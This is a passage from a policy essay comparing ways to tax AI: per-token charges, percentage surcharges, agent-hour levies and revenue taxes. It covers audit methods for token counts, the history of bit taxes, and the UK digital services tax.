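In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, instead proposes a percentage surcharge on token charges, for example 10%. The money would be held for displaced workers until Congress has a better idea of what they need. Irwin and colleagues' point-of-sale surcharge is also a percentage, but it would apply only to final consumers and only to AI companies above a revenue threshold. On the $1.80 repair, Weinberg's surcharge would be 18 cents and theirs would be zero, because the buyer is a business. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act also uses a percentage of the tokens' value, as one half of a two-part tax.

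The choice between a fixed sum and a percentage makes a large difference at the extremes of price:

| Price per million tokens | 50-cent charge as a share of the price | 10% surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 500% | 1 cent |
| $1 | 50% | 10 cents |
| $5 | 10% | 50 cents |
| $25 | 2% | $2.50 |

Cuban's charge also makes expensive models relatively more attractive. Before tax, tokens at $25 per million cost 250 times as much as tokens at 10 cents per million. After a charge of 50 cents per million, they cost 42.5 times as much. Expensive models tend to be large and use more electricity for each token, so this works against his aim of saving power.

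The plan of Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who ran for the US Senate in 2026, is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes a token tax on all companies that use AI, which would support food aid and Medicaid, and a separate retraining fund. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* describes a tax on large corporations' use of AI that would pay for the retraining fund. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) gives the rate as "a fraction of a cent per token", which is worded as a per-unit charge. The Tom Steyer campaign's *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan* uses almost the same phrase, a fraction of a cent for every unit of data.

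That phrase covers a very wide range. Cuban's rate is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token. A tenth of a cent per token is also a fraction of a cent, but it would come to $1,000 per million tokens, and the tax on the invoice repair would be $2,220. McMorrow presumably had something closer to Cuban's rate in mind. She will not settle the rate in the Senate, because someone else won the Democratic nomination (CBS News, *Abdul El-Sayed projected to win Michigan Democratic Senate primary, defeating Haley Stevens*, 2026).

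### How much a token tax would raise

Cuban expects his tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, that requires taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, and more at any lower rate. The Substack newsletter ranbeer gives a rough estimate of 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month for the whole API market in late 2025, or 18 quadrillion a year, so the tax would have had to cover slightly more than the entire market. Use has grown a great deal since then, and at June's pace China alone would use 20 quadrillion tokens in 40 days, so his figure is plausible on volume. It is much less plausible if Congress exempts cached tokens and most AI work comes to resemble the invoice repair, where cached tokens were nine tenths of the total.

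Weinberg chose 10% because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. Equal rates would give companies less of a tax reason to prefer AI, but they would not replace the lost payroll tax revenue. Suppose a developer who costs $60 an hour would have needed an hour for the repair. A 10% payroll tax brings in $6, while the surcharge on the AI's work brings in 18 cents. The surcharge would have to exceed 300% to raise the same $6, although the government might recover some of the loss by taxing the company's higher profit.

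A per-unit charge has the same difficulty. Xiang and Gao describe a Chinese firm that sells hotels "digital employees" that do routine work such as adjusting room prices. One hotel may use hundreds of thousands of tokens a day. If it used 500,000, Cuban's charge would come to 25 cents a day, or about $91 a year, far less than the taxes on even one part-time clerk.

### Checking the count

Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage audit, in which the cloud company that runs a model stands between the model's provider and the government.

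The cloud company first tries to verify the count using its own logs and the model's visible output. This is called a black-box check because the auditor cannot see into the model. A dishonest provider can defeat it by running a cheap model while claiming to run an expensive one, or by doing the reverse if the cheap model is taxed less. It can also leave out hidden reasoning tokens, which the auditor never sees. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that could confirm which model wrote a text. They also suggest research on estimating the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer.

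If the outside check fails, the auditor uses a norm rate, which is a standard token count for a typical request to that kind of model. Suppose the norm is 3,000 tokens and a provider reports 1.5 billion tokens for a million requests. The auditor would assume 3 billion, and a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would come to $1,500 instead of $750. Irwin and colleagues want an independent commission to keep the norms up to date, with separate figures for different languages.

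The idea of a token norm comes from Norway's taxation of oil. Norwegian officials set a norm price for crude oil because a company could otherwise sell cheaply to its own affiliate and report too little profit. The comparison is limited because oil passes through a meter, so officials did not have to estimate the number of barrels. A token norm would estimate the quantity itself, which varied up to thirtyfold between runs on the same fault in Bai and colleagues' tests. An average over millions of requests would be steadier, but a provider whose customers ask short questions would pay for tokens it never processed, and any provider could reduce its bill by combining several questions into one request.

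The last resort is a white-box audit, in which the provider must open its systems to an outside inspector. It is the most reliable of the three stages, but companies would fight it hardest because it exposes trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues concede that outside checks and norm rates are both unsolved. A token tax that began today would therefore have to rely on white-box audits, which they meant to keep in reserve.

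*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a 2025 paper by Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, describes one way a provider could overstate the count. A vocabulary that contains *taxes* as a single token usually also contains its five letters, so a provider can deliver the word as one token and bill for five. Doing this indiscriminately would look odd to anyone who asked to see the list of tokens, so the researchers wrote an algorithm that reports a longer list only where the model could plausibly have produced it. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Ministral models with real users' questions, the algorithm could overcharge customers significantly without raising suspicion, and the extra income was greater than the cost of running it. The study does not show that any company does this.

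Detection looks feasible, at least for overcharging. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Velasco and colleagues presented a statistical test that an auditor applies to one response after another. It caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 responses, with the chance of accusing an honest one below 5%. Hidden reasoning needs another approach. In CoIn, a system Sun and colleagues described in 2025, the provider submits a digital fingerprint of each hidden token so an auditor can check the total without reading the reasoning. CoIn detected inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases.

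A tax office, by contrast, would worry that providers report too few tokens. Providers have little room to undercount visible text, since they can't report the word "taxes" as fewer than one token. Most of an unnoticed undercount could come from hidden reasoning, and researchers would need to show that tests designed to detect padded bills can also detect missing tokens.

A government could require providers to use a single record for the invoice and the tax return, so that undercounting tokens to reduce tax would also reduce sales. Suppose output sells for $20 per million tokens and the tax is 50 cents per million. Omitting a million tokens would save 50 cents in tax but lose $20 of sales. Overcounting would still be profitable, because the provider would keep $19.50 of every extra $20. If cached tokens sell for 20 cents per million, however, omitting a million would lose only 20 cents of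 sales and still save 50 cents in tax. A single record therefore deters undercounting only where the price is higher than the tax. It doesn't deter undercounting on flat monthly subscriptions, since those customers don't pay by the token and have no reason to check the count.

A percentage surcharge needs much less of this checking. At 10%, the tax on a $2 invoice is 20 cents however many tokens it lists, and an ordinary auditor can check the payments. The audit that Irwin and colleagues designed would be more useful for Cuban's tax than for their own, except where a company uses its own AI and there is no invoice.

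### When the taxpayer writes the tokenizer

The writer David Friedman criticised Cuban's plan soon after it appeared. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarises his argument that a token is an internal accounting unit and that the taxpayer can reduce the number of tokens without changing the activity.

A provider's incentive to reduce its token count depends on the price of its tokens. Cutting the count by a fifth would save 10 cents in tax on what used to be a million tokens. If those tokens sell for $25, the saving is 0.4% of the price, which hardly justifies a new tokenizer, since that generally means retraining the model. If they sell for 10 cents, the saving equals the provider's entire revenue from them. Cuban's charge is therefore most open to gaming on the cheapest tokens, where it is also largest relative to the price.

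Irwin and colleagues are not very worried about this, because better tokenizers save energy. They would set a separate rate for each family of models, which would account for differences between companies, but officials would have to revise the rates whenever a company changed its tokenizer. They are more concerned about differences between languages. The AI Daily Brief cites Friedman's figures, which are that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many. Those figures fit older tokenizers better than GPT-4o's, but even a much smaller gap would mean taxing citizens differently according to the language they speak, which would be awkward for a country.

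The law could avoid tokenizers by counting characters or bytes. *The AI Dividend* (2023), an early plan to pay the public for the data behind AI models, proposed a small licensing fee per word, pixel or other relevant unit. Velasco and colleagues showed that charging customers in proportion to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport tokens. Languages would still be treated unequally, since one Chinese character often carries as much meaning as several Latin letters, and a standard encoding uses three bytes for it but one for a basic Latin letter. But the provider could not alter the count by changing its tokenizer. Auditors would still need the provider's records to check hidden reasoning, which is the hardest part of the audit.

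### Prices that fall, and sometimes rise

Friedman also argues that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. At that rate, a fixed charge would soon be many times the price of the service, and if Congress lowered the charge in step with prices, the revenue would vanish.

The average price customers pay cannot have fallen that steeply, because two years at that rate would turn a $10 price into a fortieth of a cent. Estimates of this size usually track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance, while many customers move on to newer and more expensive models. In China, average prices rose in 2026 after two years of price war. The institute's figures, as JRJ reports them, show a standardised average of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models, up from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025. The same issue of the Brief that relays Friedman's argument also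 mentions rising token prices.

So a fixed charge set in 2025 would have shrunk relative to Chinese prices. That weakens Friedman's forecast but supports his broader complaint, because the tax as a share of the price still depends on a price that Congress does not control. That share also varies between countries. The institute puts the price of typical foreign models at about 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times the Chinese average, so a flat charge would take nearly nine times as large a share of the price of Chinese models. A percentage surcharge avoids both problems.

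### Foreign and self-hosted models

Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called Cuban's proposal "just a tax on U.S. companies" that would make foreign models more attractive. This is a strong objection to any tax that only domestic providers pay. Irwin and colleagues would instead collect the surcharge in the customer's country, wherever the model is hosted. That would also give a share of the revenue to countries with no large AI companies. Foreign providers would have to register and file returns, and the United States might retaliate, as it has threatened to do over digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, with the European Union as the obvious candidate.

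Wossnig's computer model of an automating economy offers some support for taxing AI where the customer is. In the model, when foreigners own the AI, much of the gain leaves the country as licence fees. Taxes on robots, computing or tokens largely miss that gain, but a levy on revenue earned in the country, or on the fees as they leave, reaches it. This result depends on the model's assumptions. A percentage surcharge on a foreign provider's local sales is also very nearly a levy on revenue, so the result counts less against Irwin and colleagues than it first appears to.

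Open-weight models are harder to tax this way. If a commercial provider ran the invoice repair on GLM, the cheap Chinese model, Cuban's charge would add $1.11 to a price of 10 cents. If the company ran GLM on its own machines, it would owe no tax, so self-hosting would be cheaper even if running the model cost a dollar more. Large companies can do this far more easily than small ones, and the Brief warns that a flat token tax would entrench them. Cuban exempts open-source and local models to protect innovation. The summary of his plan doesn't make clear whether a cloud company that sells access to an open-weight model would also be exempt. If it were, much of the cheap end of the market could avoid the tax without anyone buying chips. Chip registers and hardware attestation might eventually help identify self-hosters, but neither is ready.

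Luckey also fears that the government would build a system to track all use of AI. Cuban's charge would not require one, because officials would need only each provider's total, just as a fuel tax does not require a record of who drove where. But Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, wants to tax AI use by big corporations at a higher rate than use by individuals. Providers would then have to know, and be able to prove, who each customer is.

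### The bit tax and Hungary's gigabytes

The Brief quotes the technology executive Steven Sinofsky's reply to Cuban: "Imagine a bit tax in 1995". The Canadians Arthur Cordell and Thomas Ide had proposed one in 1994, suggesting a tax on digital traffic of 0.000001 cents per bit, the smallest unit of data. Like today's supporters of a token tax, they feared that automation would eliminate jobs and that governments would lose revenue as the economy went digital. The economist Luc Soete, who led a group of experts advising the European Commission, took up the idea in 1996. The Commission rejected it the following year, preferring to apply existing value-added tax to electronic trade.

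A bit is a better-defined unit than a token, because no company can decide how large a bit is. But a rate per bit that looked tiny when people mostly sent text would be absurdly high now that they send films. At Cordell and Ide's rate, the tax on a gigabyte, which is 8 billion bits, would be $80, and a gigabyte holds roughly twenty minutes of high-definition video. A tax per token could become too high in the same way, even if token prices hold steady, because an agent may use millions of tokens where a chatbot used a few hundred.

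Hungary came closer to introducing such a tax. In October 2014 its government proposed charging internet providers 150 forints, then about 60 US cents, per gigabyte of traffic. Tens of thousands of people protested in Budapest, expecting the providers to pass the cost on. The government offered to cap the charge for households at 700 forints a month. They would have reached the cap at less than five gigabytes, and above that the tax would no longer have risen with use. The offer failed to calm the protesters, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán dropped the plan at the end of the month.

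Cuban's charge could reach households in the same way. If a customer pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses 10 million tokens, the provider would owe $5 in tax. It would have to absorb the tax, raise the subscription price or limit the customer's use.

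## Counting agent-hours

A charge on agent-hours would not depend on how a company's software splits text into tokens. The invoice repair took one agent twelve minutes, or 0.2 agent-hours, whichever tokenizer the model used.

Officials would find the unit familiar. Statistical agencies divide output by hours worked to measure productivity, and many employers record working time. Most payroll taxes are a percentage of wages, which usually depend on hours, and a few levies use hours directly. Washington state, for example, charges employers for workers' compensation insurance by the hour, at a higher rate for dangerous occupations. A legislature could set similar rates for agents, with a low rate for sorting email and a higher one for moving money.

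Human hours are a workable unit because people are hard to speed up and impossible to copy. Unlike a roofer, an agent can come close to working ten times faster next year and to splitting into ten copies that merge again within a day.

### What counts as one agent

Most agents are loops. A program sends the history of the job to a model, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the history and repeats. A natural definition of one agent is therefore one loop with its own history. Its hours would run from when it receives a goal until it returns a result.

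The trouble is that agents start other agents. Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench, has a coordinating agent that hands parts of a job to specialists, which are agents too, and a reviewer that looks for mistakes in the results, according to R&D World. Suppose the coordinator plans for 10 minutes. It then waits while four specialists work side by side for 30 minutes, 20 of which they spend waiting for databases to respond. A reviewer checks the results for 10 minutes, and the coordinator writes a report for 10 more. The job takes an hour, but the count depends on the rule:

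| Rule | Agent-hours |
|---|---|
| The whole product is one agent | 1.0 |
| Every loop is an agent, and all waiting counts | 3.2 |
| Every loop is an agent, but waiting for other agents doesn't count | 2.5 |
| Every loop is an agent, and waiting for agents or databases doesn't count | 1.2 |

It seems right to leave out the coordinator's wait, because the specialists' own clocks already cover that half hour. Waiting for a person should stop the clock too. Otherwise an agent that asks a question at 6 p.m. on Friday and gets an answer at 9 a.m. on Monday would add 63 hours to the count. Waiting for other software is harder. If that time doesn't count, a firm could lower its total by calling its specialists "tools" instead of agents, so the rule would have to count any time when a model is working, whatever the firm calls the program that uses it.

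The rules for counting agent-hours must also cover copies. Anthropic lets Claude Science users fork a session at any point to compare two approaches. If a session forks after three hours and both versions run for one more, the total should be five hours. Counting each version's full history would give eight, because it counts the first three hours twice.

### Up to 880,000 agent-hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. That gives about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

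If the figure of 10,000 is accurate, this is an upper bound for the group. Many of the agents worked for less than 88 hours because OpenAI moved them over from other problems during the run. A tax office would need every agent's start and stop times to calculate the actual total.

Anyone counting agent-hours would also need to know which agents to include. Separate groups worked on other versions of the same problem. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours, or up to 5,000 agent-hours, on the related Euler equations, and OpenAI then gave their solution to the Navier–Stokes agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, later took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. An annual total would include all of this work, but a charge or licence for each job would need a rule for which work belongs to that job.

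Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes a search of DNA data that found a system somewhat like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. About 950 Claude agents worked on the search for 21 hours, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), so it took at most about 19,950 agent-hours.

People disagree about how autonomous those hours were. Anthropic writes that its scientists gave only high-level direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. He did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, where a team had similar unpublished work. If hours under close human guidance don't count as autonomous, a firm could lower its tax by overstating its staff's involvement.

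A job that counts as few agent-hours can also use a lot of computing. In one part of a protein design project, Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips over a 48-hour session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. If a single agent ran the session, it would count as 48 agent-hours, although the allowance was enough to keep 260 chips busy throughout.

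### Fewer hours for the same work

A customer can reduce its agent-hours for the same work by switching to a newer model. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models use ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A thousand such tasks would take 1,250 agent-hours with Sol and about 667 with Astra, so a levy on hours would fall by about 47%.

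Using fewer tokens might not lower the bill at all. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that on coding tasks Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol but cost about the same, because OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra.

The same model can finish a job faster if the provider gives it a larger share of the chips. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, omits agents' exact working times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup. A charge per hour would favour firms that can afford the fastest service, and a small firm running a model on old chips would pay more for the same job.

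Merging agents has a larger effect. Suppose ten agents spend an hour checking contracts, which counts as ten agent-hours. If a programmer rewrites the software so that one loop handles ten contracts at a time, the chips do the same work in the same time, but the count drops to one. If OpenAI treated its 10,000 agents as a single system, the Navier–Stokes count would drop from 880,000 to 88. At $1 per agent-hour, relabeling them would save the company $879,912.

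A law could treat ten simultaneous requests to a model as ten agents. That would stop the simplest mergers, but agent-hours would then measure the time models spend on requests, which still falls whenever a provider speeds up the model.

### The length of the human task

News reports that AI can do "a week's work" usually refer to METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, not by agent-hours. METR estimates the human time for each of a set of software tasks, mostly by timing people. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating their chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

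An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also warns against adding tasks together. A thousand separate one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up. For the same reason, 880,000 agent-hours is not the length of a human task.

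*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

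If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 40-hour human task takes eight agent-hours. If the next model is twice as fast, the same task takes four. As models get faster, each agent-hour represents more human work, so a government that tracked only agent-hours could miss a rapid rise in automation.

Estimates of a model's time horizon are too rough for a regulator to use the horizon itself as a licensing threshold, for example at 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said with confidence which side of that threshold the model was on. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help, but the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*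 that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single estimate.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

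Office work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap partly reflects Naam's method of extrapolation, but it is too large for a regulator to assume that a horizon measured on tests applies to a particular workplace.

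### How long agents run unsupervised

Developers have described runs that lasted for days. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports minimal human involvement in the protein project after the initial prompt. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max model could work on its own for more than 24 hours. The Navier–Stokes run lasted longer, 88 hours, but staff supervised it. They collected useful ideas from the different groups, gave the agents new prompts and replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run.

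Everyday runs are far shorter. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and that only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A million 45-second turns still add up to 12,500 agent-hours.

An exemption for runs under an hour, meant to spare small users, would have covered nearly everything people did with Claude Code at that time. A firm could also stop longer runs at 59 minutes and restart them. An annual allowance for each company would be harder to abuse, as long as a corporate group had to share one.

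### What software firms charge for

The model inside an agent is usually sold by the token. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Companies that build agents on top of such models often choose another unit:

- Microsoft introduced its 365 Copilot assistant at $30 a month per seat, meaning per employee with access.
- Salesforce began offering its agents in 2025 at 10 cents per action, such as updating a customer's record.
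- Intercom has charged 99 cents per outcome, in this case a customer query that its Fin agent resolves. A customer who leaves without asking for more help can count as resolved.

If an agent took 200 actions in an hour and resolved 30 queries, the hour would cost $20 at Salesforce's price and $29.70 at Intercom's. Under a per-seat contract, it would add nothing to the bill. An auditor could not calculate the number of hours from any of these invoices.

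Some firms have charged for something closer to time. In 2025 Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, charged $2.25 for a unit that covered roughly 15 minutes of active work, or about $9 an hour, though the unit also depended on the computing used. Amazon's AgentCore, a hosting service for agents, bills for processor time by the second but doesn't charge for the processor while an agent waits for a model to reply. The model usually runs elsewhere, so the billed time can leave out the period when the AI is doing most of its work.

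### Who could keep the record

The company that hosts the loop can best record agent-hours, because its software can log when each agent starts, calls a model and stops. Registers of agents' identities are less useful, because they don't record how long each agent worked, and many copies could share one entry. For example, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in 2025, lets a company list agents in the same kind of directory as its employees, which helps to show which agents exist and what they may access.

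Activity logs come closer to what a tax office needs, but companies would have to keep them in a common format, protect them against later changes and store them long enough for tax audits. The European Union's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, while tax audits often go back three years or more.

Payroll records have a further protection that agent logs lack, because a worker whose employer leaves out ten hours loses the pay for them and has a reason to complain. No one loses pay if a company leaves out ten of its agents' hours, and if the company hosts the agents itself, it may hold the only record.

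Auditors can partly check declared agent-hours against token bills. The Navier–Stokes agents used about 130 billion output tokens, or about 41 per second for each agent if they ran for the full 880,000 hours. Suppose a company declares 100 agent-hours but its provider billed it for 500 million output tokens. That would be nearly 1,400 tokens per second, so an auditor could reasonably suspect that the company had merged many agents into one. But the check depends on a reliable token count, which is hard to get when a company runs the model on its own machines.

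### A payroll tax on agents

The best-known American proposals of 2026 are based on receipts, electricity or tokens, not agents' time. Faivre and Cen, summarising the options in recent research, list compute, tokens and AI services but not agent-hours.

Older proposals for a robot tax come closer to the idea of counting agent-hours. In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing a robot that replaces a factory worker at a similar level to the worker, and the European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same year. The Swiss tax scholar Xavier Oberson has proposed taxing companies on an imputed salary, meaning what they would have paid a person to do the machine's work. South Korea reduced a tax credit for investment in automation, and Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. They also cite an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that firms automate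 too much because each ignores the sales other businesses lose when the workers it replaces have less to spend. That argument supports taxing automation, but such a tax wouldn't require measuring how many hours the machines work.

A payroll tax on agent-hours would need a rate, but an agent has no wage from which to calculate one. Suppose Congress wanted to replace the $6 of payroll tax on the hour a developer would have spent on the invoice repair. The agent's repair takes twelve minutes, so a rate of $6 per agent-hour would raise only $1.20. To raise the full $6, Congress would have to charge $30 per agent-hour.

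A charge of $30 per agent-hour would be about four or five times what the agent's time costs. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. The software developer Simon Willison estimates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all its mathematical problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or at least $7.39 per agent-hour, not counting input. If a faster model later did the repair in six minutes, the tax would fall to $3, and Congress would have to raise the rate to $60 to collect the same amount.

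## Charging on revenue and the record of digital services taxes

A charge set as a percentage of revenue doesn't need a new rate every time an agent gets faster. A 3% levy on the invoice repair comes to about 5 cents whether the agent takes twelve minutes or six.

Revenue is also the easiest of the candidate units to audit, because firms already count it for other reasons and both the buyer and the seller record each sale. The buyer usually wants to deduct the cost from its own taxable profit, so if a seller hid half its sales, its customers' deductions would add up to twice what it had declared. A company raising money also has a reason not to hide revenue, because it wants to show investors as much as it can.

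Accountants can still disagree about a company's revenue. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to another firm's model and keeps $20. The model's maker has $100 of revenue if the cloud company is only its agent, but $80 if the cloud company bought the access wholesale and resold it. Under accounting standards, the treatment depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it, which isn't always obvious. At a 3% tax rate, the choice changes the maker's tax by 60 cents.

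### AI that nobody sells

A levy on revenue does not cover AI that has no price. The provider of a free chatbot earns nothing from the people who use it. It may sell advertisements beside the answers, and a levy could tax that revenue, or it may fund the service with investors' money. There is also no sale when Google's engineers write code with Google's own model, or when a bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

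Legislators can fill part of this gap by assigning a price. Senator Wyden's staff would do this for data centres by estimating minimum receipts from costs. Osmonbekov reports that the revenue half of the AI Tax and Work Protection Act would count certain transactions between affiliated companies. But no independent buyer pays an assigned price, so the auditor loses the buyer's record, which made revenue attractive as a tax base.

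### Amodei's 3% and Schatz's excise

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that the federal government could take 3% of the revenue from model usage and redistribute it. He called this a "reasonable solution to the problem" of AI-driven unemployment, although it was against his own economic interest.

In March 2026, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was drafting a different revenue tax, a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies, according to an Axios report relayed by Kumaresan (2026) in *AI Tax Coming?*. The money would pay for retraining, and for income support and health coverage in the meantime. "Progressive" means that the rate rises with revenue, so a firm could save tax by splitting itself up unless the law treated a corporate group as one taxpayer. "Non-deductible" means that the company can't subtract the levy from its taxable profit. At the federal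 corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that could deduct a 3% levy would save 0.63% of revenue in income tax, so the levy would cost it 2.37% of revenue instead of the full 3%.

Amodei would tax an activity, while Schatz would tax a kind of company. The difference matters for a firm like xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to Ramzanali. A tax on all the revenue of an "AI company" might apply to rocket launches. A tax on model usage would exclude them, but somebody would have to decide how much of each product's price pays for the model.

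Both plans collect money from companies that have sales but no profits. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

### Revenue thresholds in safety laws

California and New York use revenue to decide which AI developers have the heaviest safety duties. In California, any company that trains a model above the state's compute threshold must publish information about it on release and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue the previous calendar year, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how it follows that plan. New York's legislature originally based the RAISE Act's threshold on spending $100 million on training compute, but later amended the act to use the same $500 million revenue threshold as California.

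The revenue threshold roughly identifies which companies can afford the work, but it doesn't measure how dangerous their models are. It counts revenue of every kind, so nobody has to decide how much of Google's income comes from AI. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing stays below the threshold, however powerful its model. The threshold also lags behind growth, so a company whose revenue grew from $300 million to $5 billion in a single year would escape the extra duties until the following January.

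### Sales taxes that already reach AI

Some existing taxes on sales apply to AI even though it isn't named in them. Chicago treats paying to use somebody else's computer as a kind of lease, and taxes the payment. The city raised the rate from 9% to 11% in 2025 and to 15% in 2026. The tax covers customers who enter, change or retrieve data on a provider's machine, a description that reasonably fits chatbot use. At 15%, a $20 monthly subscription costs $3 more. If the invoice company's engineers worked in Chicago, it would owe 27 cents on the repair, five times what it would owe under Amodei's levy.

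Chicago exempts charges that are mainly for information, such as a feed of share prices, when the customer makes hardly any use of the provider's computer. A chatbot company might claim this exemption by arguing that it sells answers, but that argument would be much weaker for an agent that edits files and runs tests.

Maryland has charged 3% on many data and computing services since July 2025. In the United Kingdom, a consumer who subscribes to a foreign chatbot pays 20% value-added tax. Most businesses can reclaim the tax, so the British treatment is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend, a tax on consumers' use of AI that spares business inputs. Chicago's tax also applies to businesses.

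Each of these taxes applies the same rate to cloud storage and chatbots, so no one has to separate AI from other software. That would be necessary only if AI had its own tax.

### How the UK's digital services tax works

A digital services tax is a levy on the revenue, not the profit, that large digital firms earn from users in a country. Governments introduced them because corporate taxes generally depend on physical presence. A search company can earn large sums from advertising to British readers while reporting the profit in Ireland.

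The UK's tax began in April 2020. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the tax takes 2% of revenue from social media, search engines and online marketplaces. It doesn't apply to a shop's sales through its own website. TaxWatch, a British group that investigates tax avoidance, points out that it doesn't apply to streaming or cloud data services either. The tax therefore seems not to cover paid access to an AI model through a cloud company, but it probably covers advertisements beside AI-written answers in a search engine.

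A group pays only if it earns more than £500 million a year worldwide from these services and more than £25 million of that from UK users. The first £25 million of UK revenue is exempt, so the bill rises gradually from zero once a group passes the UK threshold. The global threshold has no similar exemption. A group with £100 million of UK revenue and £499 million worldwide owes nothing, but if it sells another £2 million abroad it owes £1.5 million.

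Revenue counts as UK revenue if it comes from UK users, wherever the company or its servers are. This includes what a French firm pays to advertise to British readers. The company can use information it already has to work out where its users are, and it can make reasonable adjustments. For marketplace sales, the charge falls by half when the other party is in a country with a similar tax, so that two governments don't both tax the whole fee.

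The UK government's guidance gives the example of a group that earns £250 million from UK users in a year. The group divides its exempt slice among its services in proportion to their revenue. At the standard rate, the sums work out like this:

| Service | UK revenue | Exempt slice | Taxable revenue | Tax at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | £150m | £15m | £135m | £2.70m |
| Search engine | £75m | £7.5m | £67.5m | £1.35m |
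| Marketplace | £25m | £2.5m | £22.5m | £0.45m |
| Total | £250m | £25m | £225m | £4.50m |

Firms with low margins can choose a different calculation for any of their services. They multiply the service's taxable revenue by that service's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) and then by 0.8. This gives a lower bill whenever the margin is below 2.5%, because 0.8 times 2.5% is 2%. Suppose the group in the example chooses this calculation for social media, where it earns a 1% margin, and for the marketplace, where it loses money. It owes £1.08 million for social media and nothing for the marketplace, and its total bill falls from £4.50 million to £2.43 million.

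### Three per cent of revenue, 30% of profit

The relief exists because a revenue tax ignores costs. A levy of 3% takes the same £3 from every £100 of sales, whatever the company has left after paying its bills:
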